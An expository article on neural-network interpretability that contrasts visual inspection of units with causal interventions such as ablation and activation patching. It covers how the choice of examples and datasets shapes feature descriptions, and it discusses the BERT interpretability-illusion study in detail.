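# Visual inspection and causal testing in the interpretation of neural networks

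## What looking at a network shows and what intervening shows

Interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network turns an input into an output. People choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but training sets its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what it computes. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the branch concerned with a network's internal workings, try to work out what computation the weights carry out. They can run the network on many inputs and look at the intermediate values it computes, or change some of those values during a run and see how the output changes.

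Inspecting a neural network is an older practice than intervening on it. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) traces inspection to 1986, when David Rumelhart and his co-authors published the backpropagation training algorithm and examined every activation and weight of a small network to see whether they matched a human's idea of the task. This became impractical as networks grew, and researchers turned to plots and pictures. In 2014, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus used such pictures to show that the early layers of the image classifier AlexNet detected edges and the deeper ones more complex patterns (Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). Intervening on a network's internal activations became common only between about 2017 and 2020.

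### The parts of a network

Each layer of a neural network produces a list of numbers, and each number is the activation of one neuron. In a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, the input is text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and every token has its own list at every layer. Attention heads carry information from one token's position to another's, while multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs, transform the list at each position separately. After the last layer, the network computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

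Many neurons activate strongly for several unrelated things, which makes single neurons difficult to study. One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a layer holds more concepts than it has neurons, so the concepts have to share neurons. Barez and colleagues stress that this is still a hypothesis, since neurons with several unrelated meanings can arise even when a layer has enough neurons for its concepts. Either way, a weighted combination of neurons may match a concept better than any one neuron does. Such a combination is called a *direction*, and its activation is the dot product of the weights with the neurons' values. If three neurons have the values 2, 0 and 1 and the direction has the weights 0.6, 0 and 0.8, its activation is 1.2 + 0 + 0.8 = 2.

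Sparse autoencoders supply candidate directions without anyone having to name the concepts first. A sparse autoencoder is a second network. Its encoder takes a layer's list of activations, h, and produces a much longer list, z, in which most entries are zero. Its decoder multiplies each entry by a direction of its own and adds up the results, so that h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … . Training in the standard version minimises

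‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where ĥ is the rebuilt list. The first term is the squared error of the rebuilding, and the second is a penalty that keeps few directions active at a time. Each direction dᵢ is a *sparse-autoencoder feature*, with zᵢ as its activation. No term in that formula refers to the output of the original network, which is why Mueller and colleagues class sparse autoencoders as correlational, however much their features may look like working parts.

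A *unit* is any part of a network that somebody singles out for study, such as a neuron, a direction or a sparse-autoencoder feature. A unit's *activation* is its numerical value when the network processes a given input.

### What researchers look at

Researchers usually start by looking at a unit's *top-activating examples*, the inputs in a chosen dataset on which its activation is highest. For a language model, these are short passages in which darker shading marks the tokens with higher activation; for an image model, they are image crops. If every passage is in French, the researcher writes a *description*, a short statement of what the unit responds to or does, such as "French text". Neuronpedia, a website for browsing units, collects such displays on one page. A histogram of the unit's activations over the whole dataset shows how often the unit is active and whether its high values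 are separate from the rest, which the top examples alone cannot show.

At each token, an attention head assigns weights to the tokens it can draw on, and the weights sum to 1. An attention map shows these weights as a grid of shaded cells. To picture a whole layer, researchers often project its activations onto two dimensions. Principal component analysis, for instance, finds the directions along which activations vary most, and a plot of the first two shows each input as a dot. The plot omits variation along the other directions, of which a large model has thousands. Jeffrey Elman applied principal component analysis to the internal states of a small language network in 1991.

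Circuit diagrams show components as nodes and the flow of information between them as arrows. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, reproduce a well-known diagram of two attention heads in a toy language model. The input text contains "Mr Dursley", split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", and later breaks off at "Mr D". An earlier head has stored, at the position of "urs", the information that the previous token was "D". A later head reads that information and raises the score of "urs" as the next token. In diagrams like this, some arrows may stand for the measured results of interventions and others for somebody's reading of weights and attention maps, but they look the same on the page.

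Researchers use visualisation at various stages of an investigation, from forming first hypotheses to validating results. Rai and colleagues warn that it can lead to overgeneralisation and that any claim needs support from further experiments and analysis.

### Changing something inside

*Ablation* removes a unit's contribution by setting its activation to zero, to its average over many inputs, or to its value on another input. If the output hardly changes, the unit probably mattered little on that input. However, later parts of the network sometimes compensate for the loss, which is called *self-repair*.

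In *activation patching*, an experimenter runs a network on one input but replaces a chosen activation with its value from another input. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain it with two prompts. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and stores the activation of one component, such as an attention head. The experimenter then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt, replacing that component's activation with the stored one. If the model now outputs "Paris", the component evidently matters for recalling where a landmark is. Researchers also call this method an interchange intervention, and sometimes resample ablation or causal tracing.

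A patch can have an effect without changing the model's answer, so researchers usually measure a *logit difference*, which here is the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome". Under softmax, this difference equals the natural logarithm of the odds of "Paris" against "Rome". Suppose it is −4 on the unpatched Colosseum prompt, which puts "Rome" ahead by about 55 to 1, and +1 after the patch, which puts "Paris" ahead by about 2.7 to 1. The patch has then raised the difference by 5. A component that raised both scores equally would not change the difference, which is why Rai and colleagues prefer this measure to the score of one answer alone.

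*Subspace patching* works the same way but replaces only the part of an activation that lies along chosen directions. If v is a single direction of length 1, and the component's activation along v is p_A on the Eiffel Tower prompt and p_B on the Colosseum prompt, the experimenter adds (p_A − p_B)v to the component's Colosseum activation. This leaves the part at right angles to v unchanged.

One formula covers all these experiments. For an input x, an output measure m and a unit z, Mueller and colleagues define the indirect effect as

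m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂)),

where z₁ is the value the unit takes naturally and do(z = z₂) means that the experimenter forces it to z₂.

### Encoded and used

Looking at a network and intervening on it can lead to very different conclusions, as an example small enough to check by hand shows. The network has two units, and its output is the sum of each unit's activation times its outgoing weight. The first unit equals 1 when a text mentions music and 0 otherwise, and has an outgoing weight of 0. The second is always 5 and has an outgoing weight of 2. The output is therefore 2 × 5 = 10 for every text, whether or not it mentions music.

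| Unit | Activation, text about music | Activation, text about weather | Outgoing weight | Output after setting the unit to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music unit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Constant unit | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |

Inspection immediately reveals the music unit. All its top-activating examples mention music, its histogram has two clean spikes, and the description "mentions of music" predicts its activation without error. The constant unit activates equally on every text, so it has no meaningful top-activating examples, and a researcher scrolling through units would pass it over. Setting activations to zero, however, shows an indirect effect of 10 − 10 = 0 for the music unit and 10 − 0 = 10 for the constant unit. This result depends on the replacement value, since replacing the constant unit's activation with its average, 5, would change nothing.

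Information is *encoded* if it can be read from an activation, and *used* if changing it changes the output. The first unit encodes the presence of music, but the network doesn't use that information. The second unit encodes nothing about the text, but the output depends entirely on its value.

Patching either unit from the music text to the weather text would not change the output. Patching the first changes its activation from 0 to 1, but a weight of 0 then cancels the change, and patching the second replaces its activation of 5 with another 5. Makelov and colleagues state the general rule that a patch along a direction can work only if the direction's activation differs between the two prompts and changing it can affect the output. They call a direction causally disconnected if changing it cannot affect the output, and dormant if changing it could affect the output but its activation is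 the same in both prompts.

The field's vocabulary tends to blur this distinction. Rai and colleagues define a "feature" as a human-interpretable property of the input that a model's activations encode, while Barez and colleagues also require the activation to be causally relevant to the concept. The toy network has a music feature only under the first definition, so two researchers could agree on every number in the table and still disagree about whether it has one.

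### Three levels of causal claim

In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort interpretability claims into three levels taken from the computer scientist Judea Pearl: association, the effect of an intervention, and the counterfactual for a single case. Evidence at one level does not by itself support a claim at the next. The landmark prompts can illustrate all three levels.

A researcher can establish an association by observation alone. For example, the researcher records a layer's activations on several hundred prompts about landmarks and trains a probe, a simple classifier, to predict each landmark's city from them. If the probe succeeds on landmarks it has not seen, the researcher may say that the city is decodable from that layer. This does not show that the layer computes the city or that the model relies on the layer for it. The music unit would pass the same test perfectly.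 Yanai Elazar and colleagues found in 2021 that in a real language model, BERT, a probe's accuracy in reading a property does not correlate with the property's importance to the task. Joshi and colleagues cite this result for the gap between what a probe can decode and what a model uses.

To reach the second level, the researcher has to change something in the network. Patching a component's activation from the Eiffel Tower prompt into the Colosseum prompt, and repeating this over many pairs of landmarks, might on average raise the logit difference in favour of the patched-in city. That result would support the claim that replacing this component's activation changes the answer on prompts like the ones tested. It would not show that the component is *the* mechanism for recalling locations, because other components might produce the same shift. It also would not show that the effect holds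 when the prompt is worded differently.

A counterfactual concerns one run that has already happened. The model saw the Colosseum prompt and output "Rome"; would that same run have ended in "Paris" if the component had held its Eiffel Tower value? Pearl's procedure for such questions begins with abduction, which means inferring from the observed run whatever unrecorded factors made it come out as it did. The analyst then sets the component to its new value and computes the outcome with those factors held fixed. A well-founded answer licenses a statement about that run and nothing about other prompts. Joshi and colleagues argue that ordinary patching performs only the middle step, setting the value, and lacks the explicit model of how the variables depend on each other that the other steps need. They therefore count most "counterfactual" results in the field as second-level results in third-level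 language. (The word itself causes trouble here, since Mueller and colleagues call any such edit a counterfactual intervention.)

With its weights fixed, a network computes the same scores every time it gets the same prompt, so a patched rerun holds everything else in place and seems to show what this run would have produced with that one activation swapped. It doesn't show whether the answer would have changed had only the *city* been different, which is what people usually want to know. The stored activation may also carry the information that the landmark is a tower, or is made of iron, and swapping it swaps all of that together. Joshi and colleagues list the question of when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide in transformers as an open problem.

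In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 185 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them. In 53.5% of the claims, the wording allowed a stronger causal reading than the method supported. In 12.4% the gap was two levels, typically because a probe result was reported with a verb such as "encodes". These figures are uncertain, because language models classified the claims under human oversight, agreement among seven of them was only moderate, and treating conventional phrases more leniently lowers the 53.5% to 47%. The study also counts "encodes" as a third-level verb, although it makes only a first-level claim when it means "can be read from". The result shows how easily a reader can come away from an abstract believing more than the experiment established. It is not evidence that the findings themselves are wrong, and Joshi and colleagues ask readers not to take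 it that way.

An *interpretability illusion* is an explanation that looks well supported but does not reflect what the network computes. Both inspection and intervention can produce one. Some checks take little work. Repeating the analysis on a second dataset will show whether a pattern comes from the unit or from the texts, and a *random control* repeats the analysis where no meaningful pattern should exist, such as on random inputs or in an untrained network. Ablation and patching take more work and can mislead in their own ways. A researcher who finds music in all of a unit's top twenty passages still has to decide what they can claim from that pattern and which test to run next.

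## Choosing examples and writing down what they suggest

A reader might look at the twenty passages that activate a unit most strongly and notice that they are about music. Someone first had to choose a dataset, run the network on it, record the unit's activations and select those twenty passages from perhaps millions. A different dataset or selection method can produce different examples and lead to a different description of the unit.

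### From a dataset to a description

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, applied this procedure to sparse-autoencoder features from the language models Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They ran each model on 10 million tokens of varied text and recorded where each feature was active and how strongly. For every feature, they selected 40 passages of 32 tokens, marked the tokens on which the feature was active, and gave the passages to a larger language model, which wrote the description. People can also write the descriptions, and theirs scored about as well as the model's, but people can't read examples for millions of features.

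The choice of dataset determines which units a researcher can describe. In an autoencoder with 131,000 features, an average of 30% of a layer's features were active no more than 200 times in 10 million tokens of text, and 15% were never active. When Paulo and colleagues switched to the Pile, a text collection closer to the autoencoder's training data, these shares fell to 15% and 1%. So a feature that looks dead on one dataset may be active on another. Passage length also matters, because a researcher who sees only 32 tokens at a time can't tell that a unit depends on something three paragraphs earlier.

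### Which examples to show

The quickest choice is to show only the ten or twenty examples with the highest activations. The pipeline in *ScopeSAE* (2026) still gives the describing model only these. *FADE* (2025) instead samples from the top 1,000 inputs, because the few highest activations may be outliers. However, those 1,000 are only the top 0.001% of the dataset.

Paulo and colleagues compared descriptions written from a feature's top examples with descriptions written from examples across its whole activation range. They tested each description on 100 passages that activated the feature, ten from each tenth of its range, and 100 that didn't. The top-only descriptions were better at ruling out inactive passages, but they missed more of the weakly activating ones and were less accurate on average. Descriptions written from the whole range covered more, but some were too broad to be useful.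 For example, if a feature responds strongly to violins and weakly to other music, its top examples might lead to "violins", which is too narrow. A spread of examples might lead to "culture and leisure", which fits every passage that activates the feature but also thousands that don't.

Newer procedures mix top-activating examples with weaker ones. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the describing model up to ten top examples plus five from each quarter of the nonzero activations. *DECODE* (2026) drops the separate top group and takes five examples from each of four activation bands.

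Active examples can't show whether a description is specific, whichever part of the activation range they come from. If a unit responds to feathers, most of its top photographs will show birds, so they will also contain beaks, claws and sky. A reader needs inputs that separate these possibilities, such as a feather duster or a close-up of a beak. Random inactive inputs are a weaker test because a random photograph usually contains neither feathers nor beaks, so "birds" and "feathers" both correctly predict that the unit will be inactive. For this reason, the evaluation in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* includes random inputs and up to 50 passages on which the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar direction is active.

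Chance also affects which features look clearest. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) took features from two language models and repeatedly drew new activating examples from the same text collection. Each time, they ranked the features by how well their descriptions predicted activation. Under three of the four scoring methods, the top ten features from one draw overlapped with the top ten from another no more than expected by chance. Average scores stayed fairly stable, so the problem is easy to miss. A researcher who picks one very clear unit from such a ranking may have found it through a lucky draw, and should at least record the dataset and random seed and draw again.

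### How much of a unit's effect the top examples carry

Top examples could still be enough if a unit affected the network's output mainly on those examples. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, tested this for ResNet-50, an image classifier, on the 50,000 photographs of the ImageNet validation set. The units were the network's channels, each of which produces a grid of values for every image. Oikarinen and Weng averaged each grid to get one activation per image. They then set each channel to zero in turn and compared the network's outputs with and without it.

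For channel k and image x, they define the impact as

I_k(x) = (ΔAcc_k(x) − ΔL_k(x)) / 2.

ΔAcc is a score divided by the number of images the intact network classifies correctly. The score is 1 if the network classifies the image correctly only with the channel, −1 if it does so only without it, and 0 otherwise. ΔL is the network's loss on the image with the channel minus its loss without it, divided by the total loss over the dataset. Loss is higher when the network assigns the right answer a lower probability. A positive impact means the channel helped.

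*Top Impact* is the share of a channel's total impact that falls on its most activating images:

TI_k(β) = Σ_{i ≤ β|D|} |I_k(x₍ᵢ₎)| / Σ_{x ∈ D} |I_k(x)|.

Here |D| is the number of images, x₍₁₎ is the image with the highest activation, x₍₂₎ the next, and so on, and β is the fraction of images included. If all images had equal impact, the top 10% would account for 10% of the total. The table below gives the averages over channels, and its last column divides the figure for all layers by the share of images.

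| Images included | Share of images | First layer | Last block of layers | All layers | Impact per image, relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.03% | 0.054% | 0.319% | 0.258% | 8.6 |
| Top 100 | 0.2% | 0.319% | 2.007% | 1.522% | 7.6 |
| Top 1,000 | 2% | 2.743% | 13.59% | 10.22% | 5.1 |
| Top 5,000 | 10% | 12.42% | 39.38% | 31.42% | 3.1 |
| Top 25,000 | 50% | 55.23% | 84.55% | 77.46% | 1.5 |

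Each of the top 15 images matters about nine times as much as an average image, so they are a sensible place to start. Together, though, they account for only about a quarter of one percent of the channel's effect, so a description that fits all 15 perfectly could be wrong about nearly everything else the channel does. MILAN, a 2022 method that writes descriptions automatically, uses exactly 15 images per channel.

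These percentages depend on the method. The formula adds up the sizes of the impacts, so harm counts as much as help. Because the method replaces activations with zero, an image on which the channel is already at zero has no impact by definition, whereas replacement with the average would give such images a share. The figures also don't carry over directly to sparse-autoencoder features in language models. According to Paulo and colleagues, a typical feature is active on less than 0.01% of contexts, so setting it to zero affects only those contexts. The ResNet-50 figures don't show how the effect is spread among them.

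A reader who looks only at top examples can miss some of what a channel responds to. Oikarinen and Weng divided the activation range of channel 136, in the last block, into eight equal bands and plotted which kinds of image fell into each. The high bands contain snow and skiing, and the lower ones contain many dog-like animals. Existing methods described this channel only by its snow images. Another channel, 140, responds to birds throughout its range, but to different kinds of bird at different strengths.

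Oikarinen and Weng's method describes a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, fitted over the whole activation range. For the snow channel, the sum begins 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. The plot shows that the channel also encodes something about dogs. To find out whether the network uses the channel to recognise dogs, researchers would have to ablate it on dog photographs and check the scores for dog breeds.

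### Units that respond to something missing

Sampling examples across the range of activations doesn't help much with a unit that is active because something is absent. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) says that a unit encodes the absence of a concept, in the context of a particular image, if adding the concept to that image lowers the unit's activation. A network can build such a unit with just a positive connection from one concept and a negative connection from another.

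Suppose a unit adds 2 when a photograph shows the coat of a Border Collie and subtracts 3 when it shows the face of a Leonberger, another dog breed. A Border Collie alone gives 2, a Border Collie next to a Leonberger gives −1, and a car gives 0. Many image classifiers then set negative values to zero, so the car and the pair of dogs get the same activation. The unit's top examples all show Border Collies. None contains a Leonberger, but none contains a car or a teapot either, so a reader can't tell which absence matters.

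Hesse and colleagues recommend also looking at the inputs with the lowest values, measured before the network turns negatives into zero. In the invented example, a Leonberger alone gives −3, which puts it at the bottom of the list. To test the idea on real networks, they took the 100 most activating images for each unit in the final layer before the classifier and pasted a small patch into a random corner of each image. In VGG19, an older image classifier, the average activation was 2.98 with no patch, 2.68 with a random patch and 0.94 with a patch taken from the least activating inputs. In ResNet-50, the averages were 0.18, 0.16 and 0.03.

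The random patches show that pasting something into a photograph doesn't by itself explain the drop. The evidence is weaker for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. Least activating patches lowered its average by 0.10, from −0.14 to −0.24, but random patches alone lowered it by 0.04, to −0.18. Hesse and colleagues also found channels in ResNet-50 that respond to one breed of dog and are suppressed by features of a similar breed, but they describe this part of their analysis as qualitative.

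Overlooking an absence can cause practical problems. Hesse and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of skin lesions in which every benign lesion came with a coloured patch and no malignant lesion did. They then retrained it with a penalty for using the patch as evidence that a lesion was benign. On malignant lesions *with* a patch, the retrained model was right only 17% of the time, because it still treated a missing patch as evidence of malignancy. When they also penalised that use, accuracy on these images rose to 43%.

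### How well people read examples

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested whether people can learn anything about a unit from its top examples. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, alongside two new images, and chose which of the new images activated the unit more. They did not have to describe the pattern in words. The study covered 767 units in nine image models and kept 76,000 responses after quality checks.

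When the two new images came from the extremes of the activation range, participants chose correctly about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers then repeated the test on two of the models with less extreme images, sampled at the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles of activation, and kept the examples at the sides the same. Accuracy dropped sharply at the 99th percentile and kept falling at the lower two. When the examples were computer-generated images instead of photographs, accuracy fell almost to chance at the 99th percentile. Units that people found easy at the extremes were not reliably easy at less extreme activations.

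Zimmermann and colleagues considered whether the harder test was unfair, since images at the 95th percentile might belong to a separate cluster with a different meaning. They plotted the activations of 15 units and found that each distribution had a single hump with smooth tails. This is evidence against separate clusters, but it isn't conclusive, because a unit could respond strongly to snow and weakly to dogs and still have a smooth distribution. The experiment shows that people who study only the extremes learn little about the middle of the range. It didn't test how well they would do if they saw examples from the middle too.

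Experienced readers can also misjudge features. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), two of the paper's authors rated 30 randomly chosen features from each autoencoder. They looked at the top 20 examples and at random ones from lower activation ranges, and counted a feature as interpretable only if they saw a clear pattern in all 20 and throughout the random sample. They still warn that raters may be overconfident about features that have several meanings, and may miss abstract features that are hard to spot in such a display.

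A more demanding test is whether a description fits a unit's activations over the *whole* dataset. People must label which images contain the described concept, and labelling all 50,000 ImageNet validation images for one description would cost about $600. A small random sample is cheap to label but often contains no example of a rare concept. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) therefore sample mainly images that have a high activation and also seem to contain the concept, as estimated by SigLIP, a model that matches images with text. They then correct for the uneven sampling, so that an image with 20 times the usual chance of selection gets one twentieth of the usual weight. This method gave roughly the same accuracy with 30 times fewer labels. When no such estimate is available, they suggest sampling images in proportion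 to the squared difference between their activation and the unit's average, which also worked much better than uniform sampling.

Raters gave the wrong label 13% of the time, even for clear concepts such as "lizard". If 500 of 50,000 images contain a concept, raters with that error rate would correctly mark 435 of them and wrongly mark 6,435 others. Oikarinen and colleagues reduce the effect of these errors by combining two raters' answers with a prior estimate of how likely the concept is to be present, so a single "yes" for an unlikely concept has little effect.

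They used this procedure to compare five methods of writing descriptions, on 100 units from each of two image models. The average correlation between concept and activation was low, ranging from 0.12 to 0.19. The weighted-sum method, restricted here to one concept per unit, did best, and the researchers think this is because it is the only one of the five fitted to the whole activation range. However, two of the researchers invented that method, and SigLIP helped both to write its descriptions and to choose the test images. The result fits the view that reading only top examples produces descriptions that are too narrow, but the five methods also differ in many other ways, and the study did not isolate that cause.

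### Writing a hypothesis that can fail

"Snow" is a reasonable first note about channel 136, but it is too vague for any experiment to contradict. It leaves open whether the channel responds to all snow or only to snow with skis, whether weak activations count, and whether the network uses the information. A testable hypothesis specifies the inputs and activation range it covers, the effect it predicts on the output, and the result that would refute it. The example below uses invented thresholds.

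| Part of the hypothesis | Example for channel 136 |
|---|---|
| Inputs | ImageNet photographs that the researcher has not yet looked at, plus near misses: white sand, clouds, and dogs on grass |
| Activation range | In the top two of eight activation bands, at least 80% of photographs show snow; the near misses stay below those bands |
| Predicted effect on the output | On photographs of snowmobiles in those bands, setting the channel to zero lowers the score for "snowmobile" minus the score for "golf cart" by at least 0.2 on average |
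| Refuting result | Fewer than 80% show snow, or the near misses reach the top bands, or the score difference falls by less than 0.2, or it falls just as far when the researcher sets a random channel from the same layer to zero |

The examples include dogs on grass because sleds are among the channel's concepts, and photographs of sleds often contain dogs. If the channel responds only to dogs in snow, its two apparent roles may be the same. If it also responds to dogs on grass, the lower range needs a separate hypothesis, with a prediction about the scores for dog breeds.

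If the near misses reach the top bands, the description is wrong or too narrow, and the researcher should go back to the examples. If the description holds but the score difference doesn't change, the network may not use the channel for this decision, or self-repair may have hidden the effect. The researcher should write down the thresholds before running the ablation, because someone who has just measured a fall of 0.05 can easily decide that they expected it.

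## Repeating the reading on a second dataset

Neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, seems to detect different things in different datasets. When researchers ran BERT on questions from the website Quora, the ones that activated this neuron most were about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears, suggesting that it detects song titles. When they ran the model on Wikipedia passages, the top sentences opened with a date and described an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. In sentences from novels, the top examples showed characters taking something out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase.

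*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) describes this case and argues that many other neurons behave the same way. The team had set out to find meaningful neurons and seemed to find them in a pilot on one dataset, but many of the interpretations disappeared when they tried a second.

### What the annotators saw

The full study used 624,712 sentences from four datasets: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. Bolukbasi and colleagues represented each sentence by BERT's final-layer activations at a special token that comes before the first word. This gave them 768 numbers per sentence, one for each neuron. The researchers also drew random directions for comparison.

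Two annotators read each set of ten sentences. A set was the top ten for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction, or ten sentences drawn at random. Annotators knew which dataset the sentences came from but not whether the sentences were top-activating or random. A pattern could be a subject, a phrase or something structural such as length, and it had to cover at least three of the ten sentences.

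| Ten sentences shown | Number of sets | Both found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

Patterns in the top-activating sets were also stronger, covering an average of nearly seven of the ten sentences, compared with five in the random sets. But random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so a clear pattern does not indicate that a neuron is special. The annotators found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across the four datasets.

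The samples are small, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, points out that the paper gives no confidence intervals. Standard 95% intervals for these counts run from about 61% to 91% for neurons, 66% to 91% for random directions and 5% to 31% for random sentences. The gap between top-activating and random sentences is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the study could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points between neurons and random directions. Also, only five to eight of the 25 neuron sets come from each dataset, so it is unclear how many neurons people read on all four datasets to get the figure of 2.5.

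### Why one neuron shows several patterns

Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes. One is that the datasets' sentence embeddings, the lists of 768 numbers, occupy different regions of the embedding space. When they plotted the embeddings in two dimensions with UMAP, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together, the four datasets formed separate clusters. A linear classifier also separated most of the datasets with high accuracy.

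Suppose, for example, that an embedding has only two numbers and the neuron is the first of them. The second number is near 10 for every Quora question and near −10 for every Wikipedia passage. The Quora questions that activate the neuron most are about songs, at (3, 10), and the Wikipedia passages that activate it most are about dated events, at (3, −10). Both groups have an activation of 3, so the neuron alone doesn't distinguish songs from dated events, although the two numbers together do.

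The top activations also differed in size between datasets. Across all neurons and pairs of datasets, the activation ranges of the two top tens overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, every top-ten sentence from one dataset had a higher activation than every top-ten sentence from the other, so a researcher who merged the two datasets would have seen only the first dataset's pattern in the top ten.

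Separate regions explain why the patterns differ between datasets. To explain why patterns appear at all, Bolukbasi and colleagues point to local coherence. BERT gives similar sentences similar embeddings, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction may simply be neighbours. To test this, they measured the similarity of the top ten sentences to one another and of each to its ten nearest neighbours in the full space. They compared histograms of the two sets of similarities using a score that is 1 if the histograms coincide and 0 if they don't overlap. The average score was 0.026 for directions on which annotators found a pattern and 0.010 for the others (p = 0.0004).

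The difference went the same way in all four datasets, although in the two from Wikipedia it was not statistically significant at the 5% level. Both averages are close to 0. They show that sets with a pattern are more local than sets without one, which is a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that the patterns arise *primarily* from local geometry.

A few unusual sentences also appeared in many neurons' top-ten lists. On Quora, the 1% of questions furthest from the rest filled 48% of the places in these lists. One of them, about a lyric in a Dr. Dre song, was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons. Song titles are therefore less distinctive of neuron 221 than they seem when you look at that neuron alone. Outliers don't fully explain the illusion, however, since it persisted when the researchers left out the most distant 1% and then 10% of questions.

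The third cause is that people read too much into the sets. The six annotators' averages ranged from 0.56 to 1.6 patterns per set. In 15 of the 29 random sets, at least one of the two readers found a pattern.

### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

A concept is *global* if moving in one particular direction makes sentences containing it steadily more common, wherever in the space one starts. If mathematics is global in BERT, moving in its direction leads to more and more sentences about mathematics, whether one starts from a Quora question or a line in a novel.

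A *dataset-level* concept also has a direction, but the trend holds only in the region where one dataset's sentences lie. Outside that region, moving in the same direction may strengthen a different concept or no recognisable one. A *local* concept has no direction. For example, sentences about mathematics might form one or more clusters without becoming steadily more common along any line through the space.

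All three can produce a top-ten list full of mathematics. A global concept can also produce a list with no visible pattern. Bolukbasi and colleagues give the example of a direction that combines ten global concepts, in a dataset where each sentence contains exactly one concept. The top ten might include one sentence for each concept, and a reader would conclude that the direction means nothing.

### Word counts in five activation bands

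Bolukbasi and colleagues tested whether BERT has any global directions by using word frequency as a stand-in for concepts. They took the 915 tokens that occur at least 100 times in each of the four datasets. For each neuron, they sorted a dataset's sentences by activation, divided the list into five equal bands and counted each token in each band. A trend is monotonic if the count rises at every step between bands or falls at every step.

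Five different counts can come in 5! = 120 orders, of which one rises throughout and one falls throughout. If all orders are equally likely, a monotonic trend occurs by chance in 2/120 of cases, or 1.7%. The observed rate was far higher in single datasets, between 22.7% and 29.6%, and was 1.9% in all four datasets at once.

| Datasets in which the trend must be monotonic | Observed, range over combinations | Observed, average | Chance |
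|---|---|---|---|
| One | 22.7–29.6% | 26.8% | 1 in 60 |
| Two | 7.4–10.9% | 9.2% | 1 in 3,600 |
| Three | 3.0–4.2% | 3.8% | 1 in 216,000 |
| Four | 1.9% | 1.9% | 1 in 12,960,000 |

The 1.9% success rate across all four datasets is far above chance. The 1.7% figure is the chance rate for one dataset. For four independent datasets, the chance rate is (2/5!)⁴ = (1/60)⁴, or about one in 13 million. With 915 tokens and 768 neurons there are 702,720 pairs to test, so random orders would probably not produce even one success, while a rate of 1.9% means about 13,000 successes.

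A stricter comparison uses each dataset's own rate and assumes only that trends in one dataset are independent of trends in the others. Multiplying the four rates gives 0.270 × 0.227 × 0.296 × 0.278 ≈ 0.005, or 0.5%, about a quarter of what the researchers observed. Most of the trends that appeared in all four datasets also had the same direction in each. 0.8% of pairs rose in all four, and 0.8% fell in all four. If the directions had been random, only one in eight of these trends would have agreed across the datasets.

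So BERT does have directions along which some words become more common in four different kinds of text. But requiring a trend to appear in a second dataset removes about two thirds of those visible in one. The tokens with the most trends in all four datasets are mostly very common: the quotation mark, "can", "is", "are", "was". A neuron that tracked sentence length could produce rising counts for many such words at once, so even a trend that appears in all four may not correspond to a concept anyone would name.

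### Objections to the BERT study

Bolukbasi and colleagues did not change any activations, so their results concern what people can read from neuron 221 and leave open whether BERT uses it for songs, dates, both or neither. They worked with one summary vector per sentence, so the study did not cover neurons that respond to a particular word at that word's own position. Nearly all the evidence comes from the final layer, though the researchers looked informally at layers 2 and 7 and believed that the illusion occurs there too.

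Similar results for image models suggest that the problem isn't confined to BERT or to overeager annotators. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used a program to label 123 neurons of a scene classifier with two photograph collections, ADE20k and Pascal. The program gave 60 of the neurons very different labels on the two collections. It labeled neuron 239 "pool table" on ADE20k and "horse" on Pascal. Some concepts are much more common in one collection than in the other. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's.

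Ramaswamy and colleagues also trained a separate set of directions on each collection to detect 32 concepts. The directions detected their concepts well on the collection they were trained on. But the two directions for the same concept were almost at right angles, with an average cosine similarity below 0.1, where 1 would mean the same direction.

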